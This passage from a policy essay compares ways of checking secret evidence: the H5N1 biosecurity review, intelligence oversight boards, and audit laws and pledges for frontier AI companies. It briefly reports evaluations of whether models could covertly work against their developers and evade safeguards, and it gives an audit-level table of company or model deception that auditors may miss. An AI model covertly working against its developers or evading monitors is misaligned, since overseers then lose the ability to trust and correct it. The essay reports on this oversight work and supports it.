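The Justice Department and the FBI replied on the day of publication that science had only ever been part of the case, and that the whole investigation had identified Ivins. That is a fair answer on the question of guilt, since the committee had not reviewed the witness interviews or emails, but a poor one on the science. The department's summary had said that the scientific analysis "determined" the flask to be the source, and the table shows that this went too far. If METR or SecureBio printed its findings next to a company's exact claims in the same way, readers could spot overstatement without seeing any of the secret evidence.

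### The Academies' 2025 report on AI

The Academies returned to biological weapons in March 2025 with *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, a report that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had required the Defense Department to commission. The committee concentrated on specialised tools trained on biological data, such as protein and DNA sequences, rather than on chatbots. It found that these tools could already help design relatively simple things such as toxins, but none could design a new virus from scratch, partly because the necessary training data did not exist. Anyone with a design would still have to make and test it in a laboratory. The committee advised the government to keep watching for new data and abilities that would change this assessment.

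The report drew mainly on published research and expert discussion, so other biologists can check the evidence and dispute it. They soon had grounds to do so, because in September 2025 researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, announced that AI models had written complete, working genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. The team had used a known virus as a template, so this was arguably not design from scratch, but it was close enough that any citation of the committee's finding should include its date.

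The same openness makes the report of little help in checking what AI companies withhold. Most of the disputed uplift evidence concerns chatbots, and the report does not verify any company's unpublished tests of them. Its reassurances about designing viruses do not mean the Academies have examined whether Claude or ChatGPT can coach a novice.

### The first review of the H5N1 papers

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) is a panel of outside experts in biology, medicine, security and law that advises the American government on research that could be misused. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, runs it. On 12 October 2011, eight NSABB members began receiving packages by courier, with orders to protect the contents and destroy them after the review. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of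 Mutant Bird Flu*, reprinted from *Nature*, describes the review that followed.

Two manuscripts described experiments on H5N1, a bird flu virus that rarely spread between people but had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered the virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. The NIH had funded both projects. White House security staff saw the manuscripts before publication and warned about the danger.

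The rest of the board soon joined the review, and its members spent five and a half weeks on the papers, including more than 24 hours of conference calls. On 21 November they recommended that the journals publish the conclusions and give the methods and data only to approved scientists and health officials. The board had never before asked for such a restriction. In 2005 it had cleared papers on reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, and its acting chair, Paul Keim, later wished it had taken more time over that decision.

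The NSABB had no legal power over publication, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, a 2025 retrospective. Its influence depended on whether the government, the journals and the authors respected its judgement. In December the Department of Health and Human Services, the NIH's parent department, announced that it would follow the advice.

Berns, Casadevall and 20 other board members explained the decision in *Science* (2012). They wrote that the board was unanimous, had weighed the harm of publication against the benefits, and feared someone would use the details to make a similar virus. They revealed nothing about the methods. Readers could see who had made the judgement and by what standard, but not how easy the experiments would be to repeat, which was the fact the judgement depended on.

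Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist and panel member, told *Nature* that he was at first very uncomfortable with redaction, which he considered a slippery slope. The data and the experts' analysis persuaded him that the work was too easy to copy. His change of mind gives some idea of how strong that evidence was, because a reviewer persuaded against his own inclination is more convincing than one who finds what he expected. Reviewers of AI evidence could also disclose their initial views and whether the evidence changed them, at no risk.

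### The reversal

The redaction plan needed a body to decide who would receive the missing details, and none existed. The scientists disliked the plan, and Keim said the government hated it too because officials could not work out how to implement it.

In February 2012 the World Health Organization held a closed meeting in Geneva, where Fouchier and Kawaoka presented their work. They explained that the altered viruses did not necessarily kill the ferrets, which had not been clear to everyone. *One Study, Two Paths*, an article on the dispute, reports that 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries then called for full publication. Most attendees were academic influenza researchers, so they knew the subject well but also had a professional interest in free publication.

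The NIH reconvened the board on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts. The members had two hours to read them in silence while about 60 officials and others looked on. They questioned the authors, heard unpublished data on the virus's spread, and received a classified security briefing. They then voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper, which used a less dangerous hybrid virus, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's after further revision.

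The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) includes both the majority and minority views. The majority concluded that the manuscripts did not provide information that would allow misuse in the near term. It did not think the mutations produced a virus both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The minority thought Fouchier's virus spread through the air and seemed to be as lethal as the natural strain, and called his data "immediately and directly enabling".

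The two sides also disagreed about the benefits. The majority hoped that knowing the mutations would help health officials watch for dangerous strains in birds and other animals. The minority replied that natural viruses might evolve differently, and that existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible strain in time.

Publishing this split was much better than announcing only that the board had approved publication. Readers could see that a third of the voters, after reading the same pages as the rest, still considered one paper dangerous, and that the main disagreement was over how lethal the virus was. When an AI company reports that outside experts reviewed its tests, it rarely tells the public how many disagreed or about what.

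The written findings gave a less complete account of another reason for the vote. Francis Collins, the director of the NIH, had told the members that selective release could not be set up quickly because of export controls and foreign freedom-of-information laws. They had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Kenneth Berns, a member, later said the board had found that redaction could not be made to work. The findings mention that redaction might damage international cooperation, and they call for a system of controlled access, but they do not state that the lack of such a system affected the vote. Keim and several others still preferred controlled access. The 12 votes therefore show only that those members preferred publication to suppression.

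### The complaints about the second meeting

Michael Osterholm, a public health researcher who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained in a letter to the NIH that the agency had designed the agenda and chosen the speakers to produce the board's decision. His letter leaked within days. According to CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012), he objected that the experts who discussed how easily others could repeat the experiments did similar work themselves. He wrote that the board had heard from no one working on the front line to control the virus, and that the classified briefing was among the most incomplete and "useless" he had ever attended. He said it left out the danger of careless scientists repeating the work in unsafe laboratories. He added that he was not alleging a sinister motive.

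Amy Patterson, the NIH official responsible for the board, rejected the charges in a reply described in CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). She wrote that the NIH had sent members the draft agenda eight days before the meeting and had no record of any comment from Osterholm. She also said that officials from the Agriculture Department and the World Health Organization had covered surveillance. She could not discuss the briefing's contents but said many members had told her it was thorough.

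Patterson's point about the agenda is reasonable but doesn't answer the complaint, since an agenda can be lopsided even if nobody objects in time. Osterholm runs the centre that publishes CIDRAP News, although the outlet disclosed this and reported Patterson's reply at length. Outsiders can't tell who is right about the briefing, because two people who know what happened in the room describe it in opposite terms and neither may quote it. Patterson could perhaps have published a list of the topics the briefing covered, which would have shown whether Osterholm was right about the gap without revealing any intelligence.

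Relman, another dissenter, said he had not had enough time to assess some of the new data, which nobody had yet peer reviewed. The second review took two days, whereas the first had taken more than five weeks. An evaluator with a week's access to a new AI model may well face a similar shortage of time.

Many of the board's members also received NIH money, and the NIH had paid for the research they were judging. Michael Imperiale, a virologist who favoured publishing both papers, was asked whether members might have feared for their funding. "I'd be lying if I didn't say that that thought crossed my mind," he told *Nature*, though he said he had followed his conscience. Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH institute that funded the work and was a non-voting member of the board, called the idea of retaliation preposterous. The first review gives both men some support, because all the members had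 then advised restricting NIH-sponsored research, which was unlikely to please the agency.

Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge and dissenting member of the board, wrote in *H5N1* (2014) that the board lost credibility because of leaks, some of them inaccurate, and commentary by people who had not read the manuscripts. Its members could not correct the errors because they had sworn to keep the discussions confidential. A reviewer of AI evidence could face the same difficulty if a company misdescribed its findings, and should ask, before signing anything, for the right to correct such statements.

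Ehrlich wanted a presidential commission to replace the board. It would have its own staff and budget, call its own meetings, set its own agenda and have access to security information. An agency could take only a limited part in discussing research it had funded. This would address most of Osterholm's complaints, since the NIH could no longer choose the speakers. It would do less to solve the problem of the classified briefing, because the commission would still depend on intelligence agencies to tell it what they knew.

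On 20 April 2012 Collins announced that he and the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, accepted the board's advice, as The Scientist's *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Govt* reported. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. Any virologist could then read the data and decide which side of the board had assessed the data better. Attestations about AI and biological weapons are rarely checked this way, because the evidence behind them stays secret.

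### Controlled access through IBBIS

In its 2012 findings, the NSABB urged the government to build a secure system for sharing hazardous results with people who had a legitimate need for them. Patterson wrote that work on such a system was continuing, but CIDRAP News noted that people who discussed the idea after the board's first recommendation had concluded that nobody could build one quickly, if at all. Thirteen years later, a company, a journal and a nonprofit set up a small version for a single paper.

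*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, by Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues, appeared in *Science* in October 2025. Companies that make synthetic DNA use software to check orders for dangerous sequences. The team found that AI tools for designing proteins could produce sequences that some of this software missed. They worked with the software's makers on improvements, which caught many more of the sequences but not all. The team did this work on computers and did not make the proteins.

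*Science* published the main results and left out the hazardous data and code. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit based in Geneva, holds the withheld material and has sorted it into tiers by how dangerous it would be if misused. The tiers range from summaries and less sensitive data to detailed technical data and software. Applicants must state who they are, where they work and why they want the material. Biosecurity experts review each request with IBBIS, and successful applicants sign an agreement on use and confidentiality before receiving anything. The arrangement also provides for releasing material that is no longer hazardous, and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes.

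This differs from an attestation because a sceptical scientist can apply for the data and repeat the analysis rather than take a reviewer's word for the result. Several people can do so independently, and years later, whereas the NSABB's members had to destroy their copies.

The public still has to trust IBBIS to choose well among applicants. If it approves people too readily, hazardous data will spread, and if it is too cautious, it may turn away the critics most likely to find a mistake. Outsiders could judge this better if IBBIS published how many people had applied, how many it had refused and its general reasons. Microsoft, whose staff wrote the paper, also gave money to maintain the arrangement. This matters less than it would for a hired evaluator, because IBBIS is not being paid to judge whether the paper is right. Confidentiality terms could cause more trouble, because an applicant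 who finds an error may be unable to publish the details that prove it.

AI developers could use the same method for some uplift evidence. It would work well for a laboratory trial's transcripts and marking scheme, since a few dozen qualified biologists and statisticians could then reanalyse the result, as SecureBio and RAND did with the records of the Active Site trial. It would work much less well for a helpful-only model, because anyone who received a copy could ask it new questions. Wittmann and colleagues wanted other scientists to have their data, but a company that considers its test results commercially confidential would have to agree to hand them over before IBBIS or anyone else could decide who should see them.

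## Intelligence oversight bodies that report on secret evidence

American and British law entitles certain oversight bodies to read intelligence agencies' secrets and report to the public, whereas a company can refuse to give its records to a journal or a nonprofit. In January 2014 one of these bodies, the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), tested a claim that a secret programme had helped stop terrorist attacks. Almost nobody outside the government could see the evidence for this claim.

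### The telephone records report of 2014

On 5 June 2013, the public learned from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, that the NSA was collecting records of most Americans' telephone calls under Section 215 of the Patriot Act. The records covered numbers, times and durations, but not what people said. To defend the programme, the intelligence agencies listed 54 counterterrorism cases in which it or a related programme had "contributed to a success story". Twelve of the cases involved the telephone records.

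A week after the leak, 13 senators asked the board to investigate and write an unclassified report. The president appoints the board's five members to six-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation, and no more than three can belong to the same party. The board was small for the job, with two permanent staff and a limit of 60 days' work a year for every member except the chair.

PCLOB's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) describes what the members saw. The NSA, the FBI, the CIA and other agencies gave them classified briefings, and the NSA demonstrated the system. The members read secret court opinions and inspectors' reports, and the agencies answered their follow-up questions. They also held two public meetings with academics, campaigners and former judges. They wrote that the agencies had cooperated fully.

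For each of the 12 cases, the board asked what the telephone records had contributed and whether investigators could have got the same result by narrower means, such as requesting one suspect's records from a telephone company. It then sorted the cases by the kind of help the records had provided, and a case could fall into more than one category.

| Help from the telephone records | Cases out of 12 |
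|---|---|
| Showed that a foreign suspect or plot had no American contacts | 5 |
| Added or confirmed details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
| Helped investigators set priorities in an urgent case | 4 |
| Identified an unknown terrorism suspect | 1, arguably |
| Revealed that a known suspect had entered the United States | 0 |
| Directly helped discover a plot | 0 |
| Directly helped disrupt a plot | 0 |

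One of the cases officials cited most often was a 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway. The board found that the NSA had discovered the plot by intercepting emails to an al-Qaeda courier, and that the FBI had used them to identify the sender, Najibullah Zazi. The telephone records produced only one concrete result, a previously unknown number for one of Zazi's accomplices, whom the FBI already knew about. The strongest case was that of Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego man convicted of sending money to the Somali group al-Shabaab. The records led the FBI to him, but it had investigated him before, and he was not planning an attack.

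Officials had already discussed four of the cases in public, so the board could describe them in detail. Readers can compare its account of the Zazi case with the evidence at the trials. The board described the other eight cases only in general terms, so the public has to take its word for them.

The board identified no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme "made a concrete difference in the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation". The finding is specific but reveals no source or method, and if it is wrong, one good counterexample would be enough to refute it.

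Some officials had argued that the programme could have prevented the attacks of 11 September 2001, because one hijacker had telephoned an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego. The board's reply, which readers can follow without a security clearance, was that the NSA already knew the Yemen number and could have asked telephone companies for records of calls to it.

Before publishing, the board let the agencies check its draft account of the programme's effectiveness for factual errors, but did not show them its conclusions. The report then went through a classification review, and the board stated that none of the resulting changes affected its analysis or recommendations. The White House, however, received near-final conclusions about three weeks before publication, because the board also advises the president. Readers have only the board's word that no outsider reviewed the substance,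 though five members from two parties would have found it hard to hide a change made under pressure.

### The two dissents

Three members recommended ending the programme, which they considered unlawful and of little use. Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook disagreed, and the board printed their statements with the report. Brand argued that past successes were the wrong test because the programme was like a precaution, and its records might prove critical only when the next large plot came. Cook thought the majority had paid too little attention to the programme's use in ruling out false leads and confirming other intelligence, but she agreed that the government had not yet shown that the programme, as designed, justified its risks to privacy.

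Neither dissenter named a case in which the telephone records had stopped an attack. Both had access to the secret files and a good reason to cite such a case, so their silence is strong evidence that the majority had the facts right. The two sides still disagreed about how to value a tool that might be useful one day, but a reader without clearance can judge that question. The influenza board's split vote in 2012 had informed the public in a similar way.

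Cook also complained that she could not prepare a response of similar length because the majority had given all the permanent staff's time to the main report and kept revising it until it went to the printer. A right to dissent is less useful to members who lack the time and staff to write a dissent.

### The British committee and the Russia report

Britain's intelligence oversight body, the Intelligence and Security Committee, has nine members from the two houses of Parliament, none of whom can be ministers. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, the prime minister nominates them after consulting the leader of the opposition, Parliament appoints them, and they elect their own chair. The heads of the intelligence agencies must give the committee the information it requests unless a senior minister vetoes the request.

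The government has more control over what the committee publishes than the American government had over its board's conclusions. The committee must send each report to the prime minister, who can, after consulting the committee, remove material that would harm the agencies' work. In practice, the agencies ask for particular cuts and have to persuade the committee that each one is necessary. Asterisks mark the cuts, and the rest of the public version is the same text that the prime minister received.

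The best-known example is the 2020 *Russia* report by the UK Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee. The committee wrote that when it asked for written evidence on Russian interference in the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, MI5, the domestic security service, at first sent six lines of text. Asterisks replace part of what those lines contained, but readers can still see how little MI5 offered. The committee found that the government had neither seen nor sought evidence of successful interference, and called for a proper assessment, which the government declined to make.

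The report's delay was a worse problem than its redactions. The committee finished it in March 2019, settled the redactions with the agencies, and sent it to Boris Johnson, the prime minister, on 17 October. He did not clear it before Parliament dissolved for the December election, so people voted without seeing it. He approved it the day after the vote, but by then the committee no longer existed, and a new one did not form until July 2020. Its members chose Julian Lewis as chair over the government's preferred candidate, and the Conservative Party promptly expelled him from its parliamentary group. The new committee published the report within a week, about 16 months after the old one had finished it.

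Johnson kept the report from voters without having to justify any cuts. His power to remove dangerous passages had no deadline, so it also let him delay publication. OpenAI's right to approve what its testers publish has no deadline either.

A right to see documents can also be insufficient, because an oversight body may need to ask follow-up questions. The committee read tens of thousands of documents for an inquiry into the mistreatment of detainees, but ended the inquiry in 2018 because the government would not let it question the officers it wanted to hear from.

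### Candour and delay

Both bodies have had advantages that METR and SecureBio lack. They did not depend on the agencies for future contracts, and a refusal to hand over records would have raised legal as well as public-relations questions. But they still relied on the agencies to produce the right material. The American board based its finding on "the information provided", and it recommended that the attorney general keep it fully informed and send it the detailed surveillance reports that Congress already received.

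How much this matters depends on what the agency would want to hide. The NSA had every reason to show the board its successes, so it is unlikely to have held back a stronger case. The board's statement that it had seen no evidence of deliberate abuse is weaker, because an agency would have a motive to conceal abuse. Brand noted that the programme's known rule breaches had come to light because the government reported them itself. Similarly, a reviewer of an AI company can trust a finding that the company has little proof its safeguards work more than a finding that nobody got past them.

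Public reporting also came late. The NSA began collecting the records in 2001, and a secret court first approved the programme under Section 215 in 2006. Judges renewed it repeatedly and the government briefed committees of Congress, but the public heard nothing. The board could not have helped from January 2008 to August 2012, because it had no members. Once it began work, its review took seven months, and it postponed its study of a second surveillance programme. An AI company may replace the model under review more than once in that time.

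### The board since 2025

The board's statute sets six-year terms but does not expressly require the president to have a reason for removing a member. On 21 January 2025, the day after President Trump returned to office, a White House personnel official emailed two Democratic members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, asking them to resign within two days. JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025) reports that they did not resign and then received notice of their dismissal. The chair was already due to leave, so the Republican Beth Williams was the only member left on a board that needs three for a quorum. The Record reported that without a quorum the board could not open or close projects, though its staff could continue work it had already approved.

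LeBlanc and Felten sued, and in May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ruled the dismissals unlawful and ordered their reinstatement. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Privacy Board Democratic Members’ Dismissal Overturned*, he cited the public interest in "independent, candid, and expert advice" on counterterrorism. On 1 July the D.C. Circuit appeals court (2025) suspended his order. It reasoned, Bloomberg Law reported, that only an explicit restriction in law can protect such officials from removal, and that the board's statute contains none.

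The appeal was then on hold pending a Supreme Court decision in a case about the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. In June 2026, the justices ruled six to three that Congress may not restrict the president's power to remove members of independent executive agencies (Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026)).

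The D.C. Circuit heard the board members' case that November. According to *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026), their lawyer argued that Congress had signalled its intent to protect the board by moving it out of the Executive Office of the President and deleting a crucial clause from its statute. The members could also argue that the board mostly studies programmes and gives advice, unlike the trade commission, which Chief Justice Roberts wrote "unquestionably exercises executive power". If they lose because their statute has no explicit protection against removal, Congress could add one, but it might not survive the Supreme Court's ruling either. An American body that reviewed secret evidence on AI would have the same problem if Congress placed it in the executive branch, where the White House removed CAISI's director after four days in 2026.

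The board's staff still publish reports. In April 2026, shortly before Congress had to decide whether to renew Section 702, they issued one on that law, which lets the agencies collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026) welcomed the report, noting that FBI searches about Americans had fallen from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025. Senator Ron Wyden (2026), a Democrat, objected in a press release that searches classed as sensitive, such as those about journalists, had more than tripled in a year and that the FBI would not explain why. Both claims can be true, because sensitive searches are only part of the total.

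Wyden's other objection is harder for an outsider to assess. He wrote that the board's 2023 report addressed a secret interpretation of Section 702 in a classified annex, and that the new report omitted it entirely. Williams had no colleagues in 2026 who could print a dissent beside the report, as members could in 2014 if they thought a report left out something important. She had also published an article urging Congress to renew the law, and PCLOB's *Events and Press* lists the article among the board's announcements.

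The board still publishes some criticism of the government. Its staff later reported that the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats lacked rigour and had little effect on how the bureau used its resources. But readers can no longer see whether board members from different parties agree about the same secret evidence.

### How far the model fits evidence on AI

The model fits best where a government already holds the evidence. The federal government has the records of CAISI's tests and of the nuclear agency's sessions with Claude, so Congress could give a cleared board the right to read them. The board could then compare them with what officials had told the public. The order that led Anthropic to switch off two models in June 2026 would be a good candidate for this kind of review. A board could report whether the secret concern involved biology and whether the evidence supported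 such a broad restriction, without describing the jailbreak.

AI companies hold most of the other evidence, and PCLOB has much weaker powers over private parties than over executive agencies. It has a right to the agencies' records, but to compel a company to produce records, it must ask the attorney general to issue a subpoena. Its remit is also limited to counterterrorism. Congress could write a broader law for AI, but a company could still produce only the records it had kept. Anthropic, for example, had no log of what its biological filters would have caught while they were off for contractors.

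The board also had the easier task of examining closed investigations and asking what one source of information had contributed to each. Anthropic's five published misuse cases resemble those investigations, and a reviewer could sort them in much the same way, by whether Claude had repeated textbook material, saved an expert some time or supplied a step the person could not have managed alone. The question of whether a new model would help a future attacker is closer to the one that divided Brand from the majority, and reviewers cannot settle it from case files.

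Sorting the cases would require biologists. Most of the board's members in 2014 were lawyers. A careful lawyer can establish from dates and documents that the FBI already knew about Zazi's accomplice, but could not tell whether a change to a viral protein would work. Generalists could still confirm that records exist, that a company's summary matches them, and that the company's own experts did not object. They would need scientists with security clearances and no stake in the result to assess the biology, and they would have to publish those scientists' disagreements as well as their own.

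No published proposal appears to apply the design of either the American board or the British committee to evidence on AI and biological weapons. Williams's 2026 Fox News opinion article, *After Epic Fury*, listed AI-enabled bioterrorism among the threats the government should anticipate, but she did not suggest that her board, or one like it, should examine the evidence. Ehrlich's presidential commission is perhaps the closest proposal, but she designed it in 2014 for hazardous laboratory research.

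## Laws and pledges that call for outside auditors

Illinois decided to make the largest AI companies hire private auditors rather than create a public body to read their secret evidence. Other governments ask for less, and several companies have made their own promises.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) in early July 2026. From 1 January 2028, companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must hire an outside auditor every year.

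The Act covers biological weapons. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The first route it lists is expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. But the definition excludes information that people can find in substantially similar form outside AI models. Google's biologists made much the same point about the Gemini chats that The New York Times obtained. An auditor would have to decide whether the exclusion covers a chatbot that gathers published facts from 20 papers and then corrects a novice's mistakes, since much of the uplift may come from that kind of help.

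The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the Act's main section, not whether its models are safe. That section requires the company to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments when it releases a new model. The company sets its own danger thresholds, so an auditor could find full compliance with a weak framework. Anthropic could still reword a threshold as it did in August 2026, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

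Two other rules in the same section could make the audit more useful. One forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. The other lets a company redact only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. On a plain reading, the auditor would have to check whether a claim of no meaningful uplift was misleading, and whether the redactions in a risk report were necessary. A less ambitious auditor might confirm only that the company had published the right documents.

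The company chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the results. The state does not license auditors, and a company can keep the same one indefinitely. The auditor must have experience employing or hiring experts in frontier model safety, but the Act does not require a biologist.

The company must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents it publishes under the Act. It may forbid copying and note-taking and require the auditor to read the material on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The report must describe the auditor's methods, the kind of information the auditor reviewed and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it.

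The weakness is that the company redacts the report. It must describe and justify its cuts as far as it safely can, but the Act gives the auditor no express right to tell the public that a cut hid something important. The Act's whistleblower protections cover certain employees of the developer, not outside auditors. State officials may see no more than the public does, because the Act entitles them to the report "with redactions". Another clause exempts any unredacted copy they hold from freedom-of-information requests, so the drafters evidently thought officials might get one. However, the audit provisions do not require the company to provide it.

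### California, New York and the European code

California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also cover help with weapons of mass destruction, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Neither requires an independent audit, as the law firm Morrison Foerster points out in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) says the two earlier laws mainly require developers to assess risks and disclose how they manage them. Under SB 53, a large developer must report to what extent outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, but it could comply by reporting that none did.

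Two further California bills from 2025 covered the auditors. SB 813 proposed that the state designate private organisations to certify AI models, and offered some legal protection to developers whose models passed. AB 1405, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. As introduced, neither bill required developers to show anyone their biology results.

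The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for more testing, though signing it is voluntary. Tech Policy Press notes that the code specifies when independent assessments are required. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified outside evaluators test models that could pose systemic risks, including risks from biological weapons. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they have searched for a qualified evaluator and found none, in which case they must allow for the extra uncertainty. Biosecurity evaluators are scarce, so this second exception could apply in practice.

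Under the code, as in Illinois, the company appoints the evaluator. The company must give the EU's AI Office its full report on the model, redacting only what national security law requires. The public gets at most a summary, from which the company may remove commercial secrets and details that would weaken its safeguards. The European regulator is therefore entitled to a fuller account than the Illinois regulator, although the European public may get less than the public in Illinois.

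### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord on "super intelligence", the administration's new term for AI. The accord is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but did not sign.

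Each company in the accord promises to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) in "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. An internal team must check that the company's controls work. An external auditor or evaluator then assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", and a committee of the company's board receives the reports.

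This is a narrower job than judging uplift. An auditor could confirm that a biology filter blocks everything the company meant it to block without asking whether the company should block more. The accord as quoted does not require anyone to publish the auditor's findings. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the agreement provides for no common or government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, agree on the method with that auditor privately, and keep the findings private.

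The signatories met administration officials again on 3 December. According to CNA, the White House said that they had agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026. They also committed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and would aim for their board committees to meet by the same date. Auditors could therefore start work a month before the standards they are supposed to check are in place.

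It is not clear whether the December commitments still mention biology. The White House said the companies would announce a process for monitoring their models "around critical areas", but the published quotation omits the next words and resumes with models that access computer systems in unexpected ways. The report of the meeting names no auditor.

### Evaluators placed inside companies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a more demanding approach in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to accepting them. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the pledge as one of employee-level access and reports that Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI on 12 September.

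An evaluator with the same access as an employee can look for problems that nobody thought to put in a report. A biologist with that access might have noticed that Anthropic's biological filters were off for contractors.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their assignments:

- Apollo Research will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
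- METR will carry out two assessments, on alignment and monitoring, of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and will publish what it discovers.

None of these assignments is about biological weapons, but OpenAI said the work supports its commitments under the accord, which lists biosecurity. It called the four agreements a first phase, so it may appoint a biology evaluator later. If it doesn't, it could claim to have met the accord's promise of outside assessment without an outsider examining its biological safeguards.

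Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI gives each evaluator some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on the assignment. This is more access than evaluators used to get, but someone who can see only material relevant to an agreed question may miss unexpected problems that employee-level access would reveal.

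Apollo's publication terms are better than those in the contract excerpts OpenAI released in 2025, which required testers to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. A biology evaluator could use similar terms.

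### Four levels of assurance

"Audited" can mean anything from two weeks of questioning a chatbot to years of inspections. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels to make the difference clear. Some of the authors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which stand to gain if companies buy more audits, though the paper does not represent their employers' views. The authors call their own cost estimates very uncertain.

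| Level | Time and cost | What auditors see | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of a model, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Part of the model's inner workings; samples of training logs; decision records; staff interviews | Problems in systems they did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
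| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and training data; internal messages about safety; anything else they ask for | Extremely sophisticated deception; tampered hardware |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion |

In a level 1 audit for biology, an evaluator would put its own virology questions to a version of the model without filters, but would largely take the company's word about everything else. The sample conclusion for this level, which is about hacking, reports finding "no evidence" of a dangerous ability within three weeks of testing, which falls far short of showing that the model is safe.

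At level 2, the auditor would rerun some of the company's biology tests to check whether the company had reported the results honestly. It would also compare statistical signatures of the tested model and the one on sale to confirm that they were the same. This would catch cherry-picked results and careless work, but the auditor would still assume that the parts it sampled were typical and that the company was not actively deceiving it.

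A level 3 auditor would watch major decisions as the company made them and would notice if someone switched off a filter. Someone other than the company would have to fund the auditor, and an oversight body would receive the auditor's unredacted reports. Level 4 is designed for a company that may be lying and has the resources to do it well. Several independent teams would inspect buildings and test computer chips for tampering, and employees could earn bounties for exposing hidden work. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need this level to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

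They considered level 1 the best anyone was doing in January 2026. They thought level 2 would be feasible by the middle of that year and recommended it as a near-term goal for the leading companies. With prompt investment, level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and level 4 by the end of that year.

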